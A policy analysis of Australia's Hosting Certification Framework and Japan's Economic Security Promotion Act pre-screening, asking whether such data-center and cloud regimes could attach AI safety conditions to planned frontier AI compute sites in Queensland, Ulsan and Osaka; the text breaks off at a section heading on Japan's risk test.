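# Certification and Pre-Screening of Cloud and Data-Center Providers in Australia, Japan and South Korea, and Whether They Could Cover Frontier AI Compute

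## Data centers, clouds and the ways a state can set conditions on them

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power, cooling and network lines that keep them running. Most organizations that depend on one rent computing over the internet from a cloud provider. The largest providers, called hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and a few others), sell it worldwide. The host country, where the building stands, has some say over what happens inside, if only because the building cannot move and needs local land, permits and electricity.

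Governments have mostly used that position to protect their own data and essential services. Australia certifies the companies that host government data under the Hosting Certification Framework (HCF) of 2021. Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act (ESPA) of 2022 lets the state review equipment before operators of essential infrastructure install it. South Korea has long required clouds sold to public bodies to hold a certificate from its Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP).

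Frontier AI compute, meaning data-center capacity that companies use to train or run the most capable AI models, raises different concerns. A host state might want to know that a developer has tested a model for dangerous abilities before serving it from local machines, or that the model's files are hard to steal. Nobody designed the three schemes to set such conditions. How far they could cover frontier compute depends on whom their rules address and what an inspector can see.

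### Three projects

The industry measures large sites by power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), because electricity limits how many chips can run at once. The Singaporean developer Zerra DC plans an unusually large four-building campus, the Western Downs Digital Park, on 725 hectares of farmland near Dalby, about 250 km west of Brisbane, at a cost of around A$32 billion. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, signed a lease there in September 2026. *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027* (Constantin, 2026) gives the computers' planned draw as 1.44 GW, compared with about 1.6 GW for all 163 data centers now operating in Australia. A single building at Western Downs would have 360 MW, compared with an average of roughly 10 MW for those existing data centers.

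MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026) gives a higher peak of 2.16 GW "across four 360 MW data halls", but four such halls total only 1.44 GW. The higher figure may include cooling and other site load, or it may describe a later enlargement to six halls, which would total exactly 2.16 GW. For computing capacity, 1.44 GW is the safer figure.

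It is uncertain whether the data center will be built. On 25 November the national environment regulator decided that the project needs no further federal assessment (Sean, 2026, *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next*). Within days the Queensland government directed the local council to hold off on its own decision for 60 business days, which pushes that decision into 2027.

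South Korea's example is further along. SK Telecom is building an AI data center in the industrial city of Ulsan with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud arm, and expects to start it up in the second half of 2027. The planned expansion was nearing 900 MW in September, according to Lee (2026), in *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*. The company's July announcement, reprinted in Thailand Business News' *SK Telecom Pursues 15GW AI Data Center Buildout*, set out much larger plans for a gigawatt at Ulsan and eventually 15 GW in total, with 5 GW coming on in stages from 2029. Amazon is the obvious first user, and would presumably rent the machines to its own customers. It is less clear who would use the expansion, since SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, was still describing talks with global technology companies. Among other foreign firms, Microsoft is pursuing a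 further center in Busan and Anthropic has an agreement with SK Telecom, according to 김 (2026), in *한국이 AI 데이터센터 명당?*, a Korean survey of such plans.

The Japanese project is still being negotiated. In October, NTT Data Group, part of the telecommunications company NTT, was in the last stage of talks about building a data center in Osaka for Anthropic. 东方财富网's *NTT Data考虑为Anthropic在日本建设数据中心* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports a power connection of up to 500 MW, a cost of up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.3 billion) and partial operation in 2028 at the earliest. According to a Kyodo report relayed in Thai by RYT9's *NTT เล็งสร้างศูนย์ข้อมูล AI* (2026), NTT Data would run the site, and the two companies aim to sign by the end of March 2027.

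So all three sites are early enough that a host could still attach conditions before the machines start work.

### Who is who at one site

A condition must apply to a legal person, and a data center is not one. A site can involve as many as five parties.

The first party involved in a data center is the landowner, who may have no further part in the business after selling or leasing the site. The land at Western Downs now holds a 24,000-head Wambo Cattle Company feedlot, which The Urban Developer's *Data Centres* says the campus would replace. The second party is the data-center operator, which builds the halls and manages power, cooling and physical security. This role can itself be divided between two companies. Real Estate Source's *Zerra files plans for $31b data centre campus* notes that the planning applicant at Western Downs is a project company called WDDP Pty Ltd, so the applicant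 named in the council's file is neither the Singaporean developer nor the tenant.

A cloud provider fills data centers with computers and rents them out, often by the hour. An AI developer rents a large block of these computers to train or run its models. Banks, ministries, students and other customers then use the models, for example through a chatbot.

| Party | What it controls | Rules that bind it directly |
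|---|---|---|
| Landowner | The site and its use | Planning and environmental law; limits on foreign purchases of land |
| Data-center operator | Building, power, cooling, physical access | Building and grid permits; certification of hosting providers |
| Cloud provider | Machines, customer accounts, management software | Certification of cloud services; duties to identify customers |
| AI developer | Models, training runs, safeguards | AI legislation; foreign-investment review when it acquires an interest in the site |
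| End customer | What it buys, and which data it hands over | Purchasing rules for public bodies; equipment screening for essential services |

One company can hold several of these roles. Google owns data centers, sells cloud services and develops its own models, so a regulator who can bind Google can reach most of the roles in the table at once. But an AI developer that leases halls directly from an operator and manages its own machines needs no cloud provider, so a rule that covers only cloud providers would bind nobody at that site. Anthropic's lease with Zerra DC could work like that, while at Ulsan, Amazon would be a cloud provider in the ordinary sense, between the operator and the developer.

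A state that has authority only over a data-center operator can still impose conditions on tenants by requiring the operator to include them in every lease. The tenant then has the same obligation to the operator that the operator has to the state. This works well for things the operator can see, such as who enters the building or how much power a hall draws. It works badly for the content of the computation, because an operator that supplies electricity to a locked hall cannot tell one model from another and has a commercial reason not to pry.

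### What happens on the machines

Cloud engineers divide a cloud into a data plane, which stores and processes customers' data, and a control plane, which creates servers and manages accounts and networks. When a customer orders a new server, software in the control plane checks the account, picks a physical machine with spare capacity, starts the server there and connects it to the customer's network. The data plane then handles the customer's files and calculations, and the control plane is used again when someone wants to enlarge, move or delete the server.

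The two planes need not be in the same country. A provider can keep all of a ministry's data in Sydney while engineers in Seattle hold the administrative rights to shut down its servers and, depending on the design, to copy what is on them. A rule on where data must be stored therefore does not by itself prevent control from abroad. For AI compute, the control plane also matters because its records show who has rented how many machines and for how long, which is about the closest thing a cloud has to a register of large training runs.

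Customers who share a cloud also need to be kept separate. Physical separation gives a customer its own machines, perhaps in its own locked room. Logical separation uses software, access rights and encryption to keep apart customers who share machines. Sharing is far cheaper, because one customer can use machines when another doesn't need them, but it is safe only if the software has no serious flaw. Governments debate the choice at length when the tenant is a small agency that needs a few servers. A developer that takes over entire halls gets physical separation without any rule requiring it. That separates it well from other tenants but does not constrain the developer's own conduct, which is what an AI safety condition would mostly concern.

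Training a model uses thousands of chips, working together for weeks or months, to adjust its parameters, the numbers (often called weights) that determine how it responds. The result is a set of files that fits on ordinary storage, and anyone who steals the files can use them, given enough machines. Running the model, called inference, means loading a copy of those files and answering requests. This work splits up easily, so a developer can spread it over many sites and countries.

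Whoever hosts training machines could in principle delay a model's creation, at least until the developer finds capacity elsewhere. Whoever hosts inference machines receives a model that already exists, but can affect how it serves users from that site and how well the developer guards the local copy of the weights. Western Downs would be an inference site, according to one source who spoke to Reuters, cited by Kanchwala in *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*. That is thin evidence, and it describes an intention more than a property of the building. Much of the same hardware can do both jobs, and developers now do a good part of their training by having a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed, which looks a lot like inference while it runs. A condition that applied only to "training sites" would so invite arguments about what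 a site is for.

### Certification, pre-screening, licensing and agreement

A state has several ways to impose a condition, and they differ mainly in what a company may do if it never meets it.

Certification is an official finding that a provider meets set requirements, and the buyer demands it before purchasing. For example, an Australian agency that wants to move sensitive files to rented servers looks for a provider with an HCF certificate. A provider without one loses only that sale and can still serve banks, game studios or AI developers.

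Pre-screening is a legal duty to notify the state of a plan and wait for its review before carrying out the plan. A Japanese electricity company that the government has designated under ESPA must report certain kinds of new control systems before installing them, whoever its customers are. Foreign-investment review works similarly. In September, Anthropic's Australian lease still needed approval from the Foreign Investment Review Board, which vets foreign purchases and investments, according to 李 in *边喊“AI放缓”边扩张算力？*. Each review covers one plan at one moment, so a company that later changes its behavior without a new plan to notify may not be reviewed again.

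A license is a standing permission to carry out an activity that is unlawful without it. In banking, for example, nobody may take deposits from the public without a license, and the supervisor can attach conditions, revise them, and withdraw the license if the bank ignores them. Of the four instruments, licensing gives a state the firmest and longest-lasting control. It also demands the most of the state, which needs a statute and a staff able to supervise the licensees year after year.

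A negotiated agreement binds only those who sign it, and only as far as they choose. Anthropic's memorandum with the Australian government commits the company to "align its Australian operations" with official expectations for data centers and to work with the country's AI Safety Institute. Baxtel's *Anthropic Considers Investment in Australian Data Center Infrastructure* quotes the memorandum as "not intended to have legal effect", so the government could not sue to enforce it. An agreement can still influence a company's behavior if the state offers something valuable in return. Ziegler's *Japan will den Bau von Rechenzentren mit bevorzugtem Zugang zum Stromnetz beschleunigen* (2026) reports that Japan's government plans to give data centers preferential connection to the power grid under certain conditions. A developer that needs 500 MW would accept substantial demands for an earlier place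 in the queue.

Real measures do not fit these categories exactly. Planning permission resembles a license, since building without it is unlawful, but it applies to a use of land, and the authority mostly decides once. It is also the instrument that has stopped the Western Downs project for now. Constantin writes that Queensland wants time to finish a framework for weighing the effects of data centers on electricity, water and local communities. The state is also finalizing rules that would move approvals from regional councils to the state and require developers to show community support. The halt is the strongest control any Australian authority has yet exercised over the project, and it is unrelated to AI models.

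### Four questions for every scheme

A scheme's trigger is the fact that brings a company under it, such as selling to government or being a designated operator. The trigger deserves the closest look because a company that doesn't meet it has no obligations under the scheme, however strict the requirements are for others. For example, a foreign developer that leases a campus to serve private customers worldwide may never sell to the host country's public bodies, in which case a scheme triggered only by government sales would not cover it.

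Examiners may check locks and fences, encryption, the nationality of administrators, the ownership of the provider or the origin of a component. Each bears on whether an outsider could steal data or interrupt a service. A provider could pass every check while its tenant runs a model that nobody has tested for dangerous abilities.

The company might vouch for its own answers in a signed statement, or an auditor it pays, a ministry or an intelligence service might verify them. The verifier's independence and skill both matter. An auditor who can read a firewall configuration may not be able to judge a safety evaluation of a model, which far fewer people can do.

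Penalties for a breach range from a letter of complaint, through loss of a certificate, to an order to remove equipment, enforceable by fines or prison. Their effect depends on the party penalized. Losing a government certificate is serious for a company that relies on public contracts, but it may cost a developer whose customers are nearly all abroad less than a week's electricity.

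## Certification and ownership controls in Australia

Australian government agencies have moved much of their computing from government-run buildings to private data centers. For years the main aim was to save money. A 2010 federal strategy set a target of A$1 billion in savings over 15 years, and by 2017 the government was on course to meet it, according to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), the federal body for digital policy. By then the DTA was also worried that a private owner could sell a data center to a buyer the government distrusted, and that the government would have to pay to move its systems out.

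In 2016, Chinese investors bought nearly half of the parent company of Global Switch, whose Sydney data center held some of the Australian government's most sensitive files. Chanthadavong's *Data sovereignty policy arrives* describes the Whole-of-Government Hosting Strategy, which the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) released in March 2019, as a long-awaited response to that purchase. The strategy promised two levels of certification for data centers, the upper to be called Certified Sovereign Data Centre. According to the DTA's *Release of the Hosting Certification Framework* (2021), the agency had changed "Sovereign" to "Strategic" after industry feedback, but not the requirements, by the time it released the Hosting Certification Framework (HCF) in March 2021. The new name fits better because the upper level does not require Australian owners.

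On 1 May 2023 the government moved the scheme to the Department of Home Affairs, which coordinates federal policy on cyber security and now decides who gets a certificate. The department's *Safeguarding Australian Government data* page says the move was meant to put similar functions in one department.

### A rule for agencies and a contract for providers

*A cloud hangs over Amazon data certification* (Brookes) points out that the HCF has no statutory basis. The government relies instead on its internal security rules and a contract with each provider. The rules, called the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), require agencies to buy certified hosting. The government added the HCF to them in mid-2022 (Digital Transformation Agency, 2023). The contract is called the Deed of Certification, and a company that never signs it has no duties under the HCF, even if it owns the largest data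 center in the country.

According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Framework overview*, agencies must use certified providers for sensitive government data, whole-of-government systems (those that serve many agencies) and systems rated PROTECTED. PROTECTED is the lowest of Australia's three security classifications, below SECRET and TOP SECRET, so certification alone does not clear a provider to hold the most secret files. Agencies can place non-sensitive data with any provider their own risk assessment allows.

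The rule took effect on 30 June 2022 in a weaker form than the government had planned. Stuart Robert, the minister then responsible, had wanted it to cover projects already under way. Brookes reports in *Cloud giants certified while others wait on sovereignty scheme* that, with dozens of applicants still waiting, the DTA limited it to new contracts and extensions of old ones. The agency also exempted software sold as an online service and companies that manage other people's systems "until the next iteration of the policy". A ministry that subscribes to a chatbot is buying an online service, so the chatbot's maker would not seem to need a certificate. The machines that run the chatbot might need one, depending on how the ministry classifies the data it enters.

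### From application to certificate

Only data-center operators and cloud providers that sell hosting directly to Australian government customers may apply for certification. The owner of a campus built for one private tenant could not apply unless it also planned to sell space to government agencies.

An eligible company registers its interest and receives an assessment pack. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Hosting Certification steps* page, the pack contains the Deed, a declaration, a non-disclosure agreement and a set of control objectives, all of which the applicant must sign and return before the formal assessment starts. Government assessors, or a team they authorize, then read documents, inspect the site and hold workshops with the applicant, which takes three to six months on average. Outside specialists supply some of the evidence. Assessors accredited under the government's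 IRAP program report on cyber security, and accredited consultants report on whether walls, doors and locks meet the standard.

The Department of Home Affairs' *Hosting Certification Framework (HCF) Application and Readiness Guide* sorts the requirements into sixteen categories. On ownership, the applicant must show that "low-risk entities" own most of the company, and that whoever controls it will make decisions consistent with the interests of the Commonwealth (the federal government). The guide does not define "low-risk", so Home Affairs has to judge each investor. The applicant must also disclose any risk from the owners of the land, the building and the core equipment.

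The applicant must show that foreign entities in the supply chain pose no risk to the Commonwealth. Under the guide, that chain includes the suppliers of water, gas and back-up power as well as computer parts. Low-risk entities must own and control the companies that provide guards, cleaners and maintenance staff.

Workers need at least a Negative Vetting Level 1 clearance, which allows access to material up to SECRET, to enter a secured area without an escort. To work unescorted elsewhere in the facility, they need the lower Baseline clearance. Escorts also need the clearance for the area, so an operator cannot get around the rule by having one uncleared worker accompany another.

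None of the sixteen categories directly requires data to stay in Australia. Where data is held depends on other rules, mainly the one for cloud providers. A cloud provider may host the certified service only in facilities that hold the appropriate HCF certificate, or that the government has fully assessed and found satisfactory. The certified facilities are in Australia. The rule also prevents a cloud provider from avoiding the checks on owners, guards and power supply by renting data halls from an operator that would fail them.

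For example, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Certificate of Hosting Certification* for AUCloud, a Canberra provider, lists the same cloud service five times, once for each facility (EC1, EC2, EC3, F1 and F2), with a separate number for each entry. The facility codes match buildings that Canberra Data Centres has had certified separately.

Operators can also certify only an enclave, an area with a clear perimeter built to the government's specifications, rather than a whole building. The other halls can then serve private customers.

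The HCF restricts where staff are located less than where data is held. The guide requires the applicant to show how it manages access by remote support workers "within and outside of Australia", so engineers abroad may hold some access rights to a certified cloud. The data plane must stay in Australia, but parts of the control plane can extend abroad if the assessors approve.

A successful applicant gets an identification number for each service, which it quotes when bidding for contracts. The Department of Home Affairs does not announce which applicants failed. According to its *Government Customers* page, certificates don't expire, but holders must file a declaration every year and a list of their government contracts twice a year. They also undergo an annual review and must report significant changes when they occur.

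### The two levels compared

The government publishes only an outline of how Certified Strategic and Certified Assured differ. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin compared the two levels in more detail when the framework was new, and the table combines its reading with the department's current descriptions.

| Clause | Certified Strategic | Certified Assured |
|---|---|---|
| Government's say over owners | The provider lets the government specify ownership and control conditions | No power to specify conditions |
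| Initial assessment | More extensive | Detailed |
| Changes of ownership, control or operation | Guarantees against significant harmful change while current government contracts last | Contract clauses that discourage change through financial penalties |
| Cost of moving out after a breach | The provider pays the full reasonable cost | The provider pays a smaller penalty |
| Staff and remote support | Vetting of key personnel; remote support only from locations that pose no risk to the Commonwealth | Not among the requirements in the firm's 2021 comparison |
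| Risk management | The provider must comply with a risk-management framework | Not among the requirements in the firm's 2021 comparison |
| Reporting | More frequent reports and stricter disclosure | Fewer reports |
| Critical infrastructure law | Holders are exempt from running a separate risk program | No exemption |

Which certification level carries the promise to avoid harmful changes is less settled than the table suggests. Gilbert + Tobin places the promise to avoid changes that would hurt public confidence, the Commonwealth's interests or the certainty of services at the Strategic level. Holding Redlich's *Data Sovereignty and the Digital Transformation Agency's Hosting Certification Framework* (2021) attributes nearly the same words to the Assured level and describes the Strategic promise as stricter, restricting any significant change that would affect agencies' risk. Both law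 firms treat Strategic as the heavier commitment, but the Deed determines exactly how the two levels differ.

The Department of Home Affairs' *Certified Service Providers* page listed thirteen data-center companies and sixteen cloud services in May 2026, all certified as Strategic. Providers have little reason to go through a months-long assessment for the lower level, Assured, when buyers ask for Strategic. The DTA told agencies in 2023 that they had to use a Strategic provider for sensitive or classified information. The overview now on the Home Affairs site allows Assured for sensitive data when an agency's risk is low, but Home Affairs expects most agencies to ask for Strategic.

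### What the government controls when it controls ownership

The HCF covers both ownership and control, which different parties can hold. A pension fund may own most of an operator and never interfere with it, while a security contractor with no shares controls who enters the facility. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the 2021 framework applied its ownership and control provisions to the land, the building, the core infrastructure (generators, power and cooling), physical access security, and the systems that monitor the facility. An operator that rents its land or hires its guards may have to pass the government's conditions on to the landlord or the guard company before it qualifies.

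Outsiders can't easily establish which conditions the government may specify. The overview mentions only "ownership and control conditions". The details belong in the Deed, which applicants receive with the non-disclosure agreement after registering. The public documents give no percentage at which a new shareholder's stake becomes unacceptable. The readiness guide requires a majority of low-risk owners, but that requirement alone would not have excluded the Chinese stake of 2016, which was 49%. The government would have had to object on the separate ground of who sets the company's strategy, which a large minority investor may or may not do.

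Changes get broader treatment. Holders must report any potential or upcoming "Relevant Change" that may adversely affect the Commonwealth. The department's list covers:

- changes in the board, management, personnel or subcontractors;
- changes in strategic direction, ownership or operations;
- changes in security measures or procedures;
- the sale of land in Australia, and the transfer or surrender of leases and other property;
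- anything else that could harm security or operations.

Even a new subcontractor can trigger the duty to report. But the duty depends on whether the change could harm the Commonwealth, and the provider judges this first, since the government can't object to a change it hasn't heard about. Reporting is also a weaker duty than pre-screening, because the public text requires the provider to give advance notice but not to wait for an answer.

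The DTA's 2023 article gives the example of a private company that hosts the border-management system and finds a buyer whose ownership runs counter to Australia's interests. The agency writes that the HCF ensures that the government hears of the sale, that customers take part in "providing informed consent", and that controls are in place to avoid the cost of moving the systems elsewhere. The agency does not claim a power to stop the sale, for which the government would need its foreign-investment law. But a Strategic provider that goes through with a harmful change breaks its guarantee under the HCF.

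A provider that breaches the contract would have to pay the government's costs of moving its systems out, which officials call re-platforming. Brookes reports that when Amazon Web Services (AWS) was certified, its whole-of-government contract had grown from A$39 million to more than A$283 million in two years. The bill would depend on moving costs rather than the contract's value, but a customer of that size has a lot to move, so AWS had a lot at stake. People in the industry also told Brookes that the government had wide discretion to decide which risks were serious enough to breach the contract.

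So the penalty is compensation more than punishment, and it grows with the amount of government work on the provider's machines. A provider hosting fifty agencies would owe an enormous amount, while one hosting a single small agency and a very large AI tenant would owe too little to matter to it. The provider could also lose its certificate and the sales that depend on it.

### Foreign owners, foreign law and the American clouds

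The 2019 strategy treated foreign ownership and foreign law as separate risks. According to a passage quoted by the trade publication ARN, an agency cannot control whether telecommunications lines leased by a hosting company come under foreign ownership, whether the contract is "subject to elements of foreign law", or whether the equipment moves abroad. A company can pose one of these risks without the others. For example, a Chinese investor might own an operator that does all its business under Australian law, while an Australian company with a large American business may have to answer to American courts.

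Several categories in the HCF guide concern ownership, control or foreign suppliers, but none covers how a provider would respond to a foreign government's demand for data. The Deed may cover this. Andrew Mitchell, a law professor at Monash University, considers the omission a real gap. In *A sovereign Australian government data framework*, he cites the US CLOUD Act, under which American authorities can ask a US-based company to give up data wherever it is stored. He argues that hosts of government data should be Australian-owned and based in Australia. Macquarie Telecom, an Australian hosting company that competes with the American clouds, funded the research behind the article. The funding is a reason for caution about his remedy, but it doesn't change the fact that the legal exposure is real.

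Australian ownership would not remove the exposure completely, because American law can also reach foreign companies that do business in the United States. It would help most if the host did no business there. The exposure also depends on what the host can hand over. A data-center operator usually has no access to its tenants' files, whereas a cloud provider runs the software that stores them. If the agency encrypts its data and keeps the keys to itself, even the cloud provider can hand over only encrypted files, although data is harder to protect this way while a machine is processing it.

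The government chose not to exclude foreign companies. AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM were all on the Strategic list in May 2026. AWS joined with the first group of clouds in October 2021. Microsoft followed almost two months later as the fifth cloud on the list, according to iTnews' *Microsoft becomes 'certified strategic' cloud provider*. Oracle and IBM joined in the first half of 2022, and Google became the ninth in June, as iTnews' *Google Cloud joins AWS, Azure in gov data sovereignty scheme* reports. All five signed up within about eight months, although Mike Pezzullo, then the top official at Home Affairs, had warned that tighter data controls would "not be attractive" to international cloud companies.

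The terms on which the providers signed are mostly unknown. The certificates for AWS, Google and Microsoft cover only their Australian regions, meaning their groups of data centers in the country. At the Strategic level, each company must have accepted ownership and control conditions and promised to pay for a move after a breach. But Brookes understood that some early certificates, reportedly including that of AWS, rested on undertakings to comply fully later. AWS would not say whether it had given any. The DTA declined to publish undertakings and refused a freedom-of-information request for those of AWS from Brookes' outlet, InnovationAus.

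The five certificates show that the largest American cloud providers will accept a host country's conditions on ownership and staff in return for access to government contracts, but they don't prove that a hyperscaler can meet every requirement. Only AWS and the government know how demanding those conditions were for the company in 2021.

### The Global Switch site in Sydney

The case behind much of this policy lasted nearly nine years. In 2016 the Chinese consortium Elegant Jubilee paid A$4 billion for 49% of Aldersgate Investments, the London-based parent of Global Switch. Chanthadavong writes that the Australian government stored some of its most classified files, including defense and intelligence files, at the company's data centers. The government no longer trusted the people who might come to control the building, even though the machines were still in Sydney and subject to Australian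 law.

Departments took years to leave Global Switch. By Brookes' account, several large departments "scrambled" to get out in 2020, reportedly at a cost of around A$500 million. The Department of Defence had moved only its classified data by that year's deadline, and in 2021 it had to sign a five-year extension with Global Switch to finish moving the rest. A customer in a hurry to leave a landlord it distrusts has little bargaining power, which the HCF's cost clause is meant to correct. The government had no such clause when the Chinese investors arrived, three years before the Hosting Strategy and five before the HCF.

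The HCF then shut the site out of new government business. Information Age, the magazine of Australia's professional body for computing, described the scheme in 2021 as "designed to marginalise China-owned data centre operators". No published rule names China, but such a rule is unnecessary because assessors decide which owners are low-risk. Private customers could stay. AWS was using the Sydney site when it received its Strategic certificate. This may not have broken the certified-facility rule, which concerns the places that host certified services, but an undertaking might have dealt with AWS's use of the site.

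In December 2024 DigiCo Infrastructure REIT, a property trust listed in Australia, acquired the site, two large adjoining data centers near the center of Sydney that it calls SYD1. DigiCo paid for upgrades to security, technology and operations, and brought in Thales Australia, a defense and security company, to work on them. It announced the Strategic certificate on 11 August 2025 in a statement to the stock exchange, summarized in *DigiCo's Sydney data centre becomes 'certified strategic' by Home Affairs* (Pollock, 2025). According to *Sydney data centre granted Certified Strategic status* (GovTech Review, 2025), DigiCo called this the first time that the private sector and government had together returned "a critical national infrastructure asset" to Australian operation and management.

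Home Affairs lists SYD1 as an enclave, so the certificate covers only a separated part of the campus, which is narrower than the announcement. It lists DigiCo's BNE2 site as a whole facility.

The HCF did not force the Chinese investors to sell, because Global Switch had not signed a Deed and so had no commitments to breach. The scheme did make the site worth less to them than to an owner who could win government tenants. That may have encouraged the sale, though many other things affect the price of a data center. Australian ownership was not enough for the site to qualify, and DigiCo also needed eight months and a program of security upgrades.

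### The same owner with a new tenant

Global Switch's shareholders changed, but most of what went on in the building stayed the same. The opposite could happen at an AI campus. A certified operator could keep the same shareholders, directors and guards, and hold government machines in one enclave, while leasing all its other halls to a foreign AI developer that fills them with its own chips.

Little has changed for the government's data. The guide's category on customers covers how the operator separates government data from other data in the same building. The one check on customers' identity named in the department's documents requires the operator to demonstrate that nobody on Australia's sanctions list has access to the facility. Any ordinary American AI company would pass this check, and the requirements do not cover what customers compute.

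The operator might still have to report the lease. The list of Relevant Changes includes changes in "operations" or "strategic direction" and the disposal of any lease or real estate, so a long lease of nearly the whole campus could well qualify. It is less clear whether the lease may adversely affect the Commonwealth. A tenant that draws nine-tenths of the site's electricity could strain the power and cooling that the government's enclave shares. An operator that earns nearly all its rent from one customer will also listen to that customer about budgets, staff and expansion, which gives the tenant influence over the company's direction without owning any shares. The guide's reference to "individuals and parties" that make strategic decisions is broad enough to include such a tenant.

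A cautious operator would report such a lease, and Home Affairs could then ask about separation, back-up power or the tenant's influence. Home Affairs would have no obvious grounds to ask whether the tenant had tested its models for dangerous abilities.

If the developer also takes over the government's enclave, the agencies have to leave first, and they might have a claim for the cost of moving. The government then has no data in the building to protect and no future moving costs to claim, and the operator needs its certificate only if it wants agencies back.

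A certified cloud provider can host the same developer even more easily. The developer could rent every spare machine without any change to the provider's owners, staff or buildings. Renting out machines is the provider's ordinary business, so it would probably have no Relevant Change to report.

Control under the HCF concerns the people, rooms and services around government data. A developer can have the use of almost all of a site's computing power without changing who holds that kind of control.

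### Complaints and the government's response

Uptake was slow, with only three vendors certified nearly six months after the release, according to InnovationAus. In June 2022, when the rule was about to bind agencies, nine cloud providers and seven other companies had been certified, while dozens more were waiting, some reportedly for over six months. The DTA responded by letting agencies apply for exemptions when their supplier's certificate was pending and by limiting the rule to new and extended contracts. By March 2023, 22 providers were certified. That is a respectable number for a scheme whose checks extend to cleaners and water suppliers, but it left many agencies with few providers to choose from.

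The companies complained about both the cost of the assessment and the open-ended cost of a breach. Some told Brookes that the policy was close to unworkable and created huge barriers for newcomers. A hyperscaler can spread the cost of lawyers, clearances and building work over many more contracts than a small Australian host can, so a scheme meant to reduce dependence on foreign owners may favor the biggest foreign companies. The list of certified clouds gives this worry only limited support, because it includes a good number of small local firms, such as Vault Cloud and Sliced Tech, as well as the American giants. Robert argued that clearances, security assessments and guarantees on exit costs protected public money as well as data, and he could point to the several hundred million dollars that the Global Switch departures had cost.

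The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. In 2021 Vault Cloud published its own undertakings, which showed that it still had to obtain a supply-chain security certificate and get clearances for its board members and non-operational managers. Its chief executive, Rupert Taylor-Price, warned that people would otherwise assume that "certified" meant compliant. Vault had a commercial interest in embarrassing a larger rival, but his point holds, because Vault itself was certified with two requirements unmet. An agency can confirm that a supplier has a certificate without learning which requirements it has yet to meet. The list also gives no reasons for departures. Kyndryl, an IT services company that iTnews counted among the Strategic clouds in 2022, was missing from it in May 2026.

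Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of a host's unmet requirements would help an attacker. Even Taylor-Price acknowledged that other companies' undertakings might contain sensitive information. The DTA declined to publish anything, though the government could publish the type of requirement and the deadline without the technical details.

The Department of Home Affairs has since conceded much of the criticism. Its *Hosting Certification Framework Invitation to Consultation* (2025) proposes a simpler application process that takes account of other security certificates, clearer definitions and better communication. It also proposes periodic audits, tighter incident reporting and graduated sanctions. Graduated sanctions would be an improvement because a department that can choose only between a letter and a ruinous bill will usually send the letter, particularly if the provider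 runs systems the department cannot quickly replace.

The Department of Home Affairs plans to put the new obligations into a revised Deed and then move existing providers onto it. According to its *Service Providers* page, the department paused new registrations on 3 November 2025 until the reforms are complete, and certified companies can't add sites or services that need a supplementary assessment. This protects the companies already on the list from new competitors, because a provider must be registered before it can bid for work that needs a certificate.

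In April 2026 Home Affairs opened a six-week consultation on the revised Deed, but only to companies that already hold certificates (Gliddon, 2026, *Government to strengthen security and governance rules for cloud, data hosting platforms*). These companies have the most direct interest in the text and the most to gain from keeping its penalties mild.

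## How Japan screens critical equipment before installation

Japan's screening binds companies by statute, whether or not they want government business, unlike Australia's certification, which binds a provider that signs a contract. Under Chapter III of the Economic Security Promotion Act, designated operators of essential services must go through pre-screening before they bring important equipment into use or outsource its maintenance. Skipping this step is a crime. The duty took effect on 17 May 2024.

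The government wants to prevent anyone abroad from shutting down a power grid or a payment network through the operator's own equipment. The Act covers interference from outside Japan by anyone. Matsumoto and Ishikawa (2024), two lawyers who wrote about the scheme shortly before it began, describe the danger more narrowly, as cyberattacks by foreign governments.

### How a company comes under the scheme

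The Act lists sectors, and a cabinet order specifies which kinds of business in each sector are covered. The ministry responsible for a sector then sets criteria, usually based on size, and its minister designates the companies that meet them and publishes their names in the official gazette. *System for Ensuring Stable Provision of Specified Essential Infrastructure Services* (2025), a briefing from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the scheme, lists fifteen sectors: electricity, gas, oil, water, railways, trucking, international shipping, ports (added on 1 April 2025), air transport, airports, telecommunications, broadcasting, post, finance and credit cards.

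Japan designates operators mostly by how much the country would lose if their service stopped. A power generator qualifies if it has at least 500,000 kilowatts of capacity. A water utility qualifies if it serves more than a million people, because emergency supplies from neighboring cities and prefectures could not cover that many. A bank qualifies if it has at least 10 trillion yen in deposits, 10 million accounts or 10,000 cash machines. A messaging service needs at least 60 million users and a role in public services. All ten regional grid companies and every oil refiner are designated regardless of size, while electricity retailers are exempt.

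Foreign ownership does not affect whether the Act covers a company. Aflac Life Insurance Japan, which belongs to an American insurer, is on the list of covered companies along with Nippon Life. The Act can therefore bind a foreign group's Japanese company if it works in a listed sector. Before the June 2026 amendment, the list of sectors did not include data centers or AI development as sectors of their own.

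A newly designated operator has six months before the duty to notify applies. The minister can demand information from companies in the sector to find out whether they meet the designation criteria, and must cancel the designation of any operator that no longer meets them.

### Critical facilities and the two acts an operator must notify

A "facility" under the Act can be a machine, a device or a computer program. According to the English text on Japanese Law Translation, a government website, a critical facility is one that the service needs in order to run reliably and that someone abroad would be likely to use to disrupt that service. Each ministry lists the facilities in its sector that meet both conditions.

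The lists of critical facilities consist mostly of control systems. They include the system that sets routes for trains, the system that handles a bank's deposits and transfers, and the equipment that regulates the current to airport runway lights. For power stations, they include the unit that controls the station's output but not the turbine. The ministries also list components, such as servers, operating systems and applications, whose makers have to disclose information too. An operator doesn't have to report on the makers of unlisted parts.

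Operators must notify the government of two kinds of act:

- **Introducing a critical facility from another enterprise.** This includes replacing a system and changing its functions. Supply from within the operator's own corporate group is exempt, unless the product contains someone else's critical facility.
- **Entrusting its maintenance, management or operation to another enterprise.** This includes renewing an existing contract, even when the renewal is automatic and nothing else changes.

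Equipment already in service on 17 May 2024 needed no notification. An operator can also replace a component in such a system without notification if the system's functions stay the same. Control systems can run for many years, so some equipment will remain outside this part of the screening for a long time, although each renewal of its maintenance contracts requires a new filing.

### The risk test

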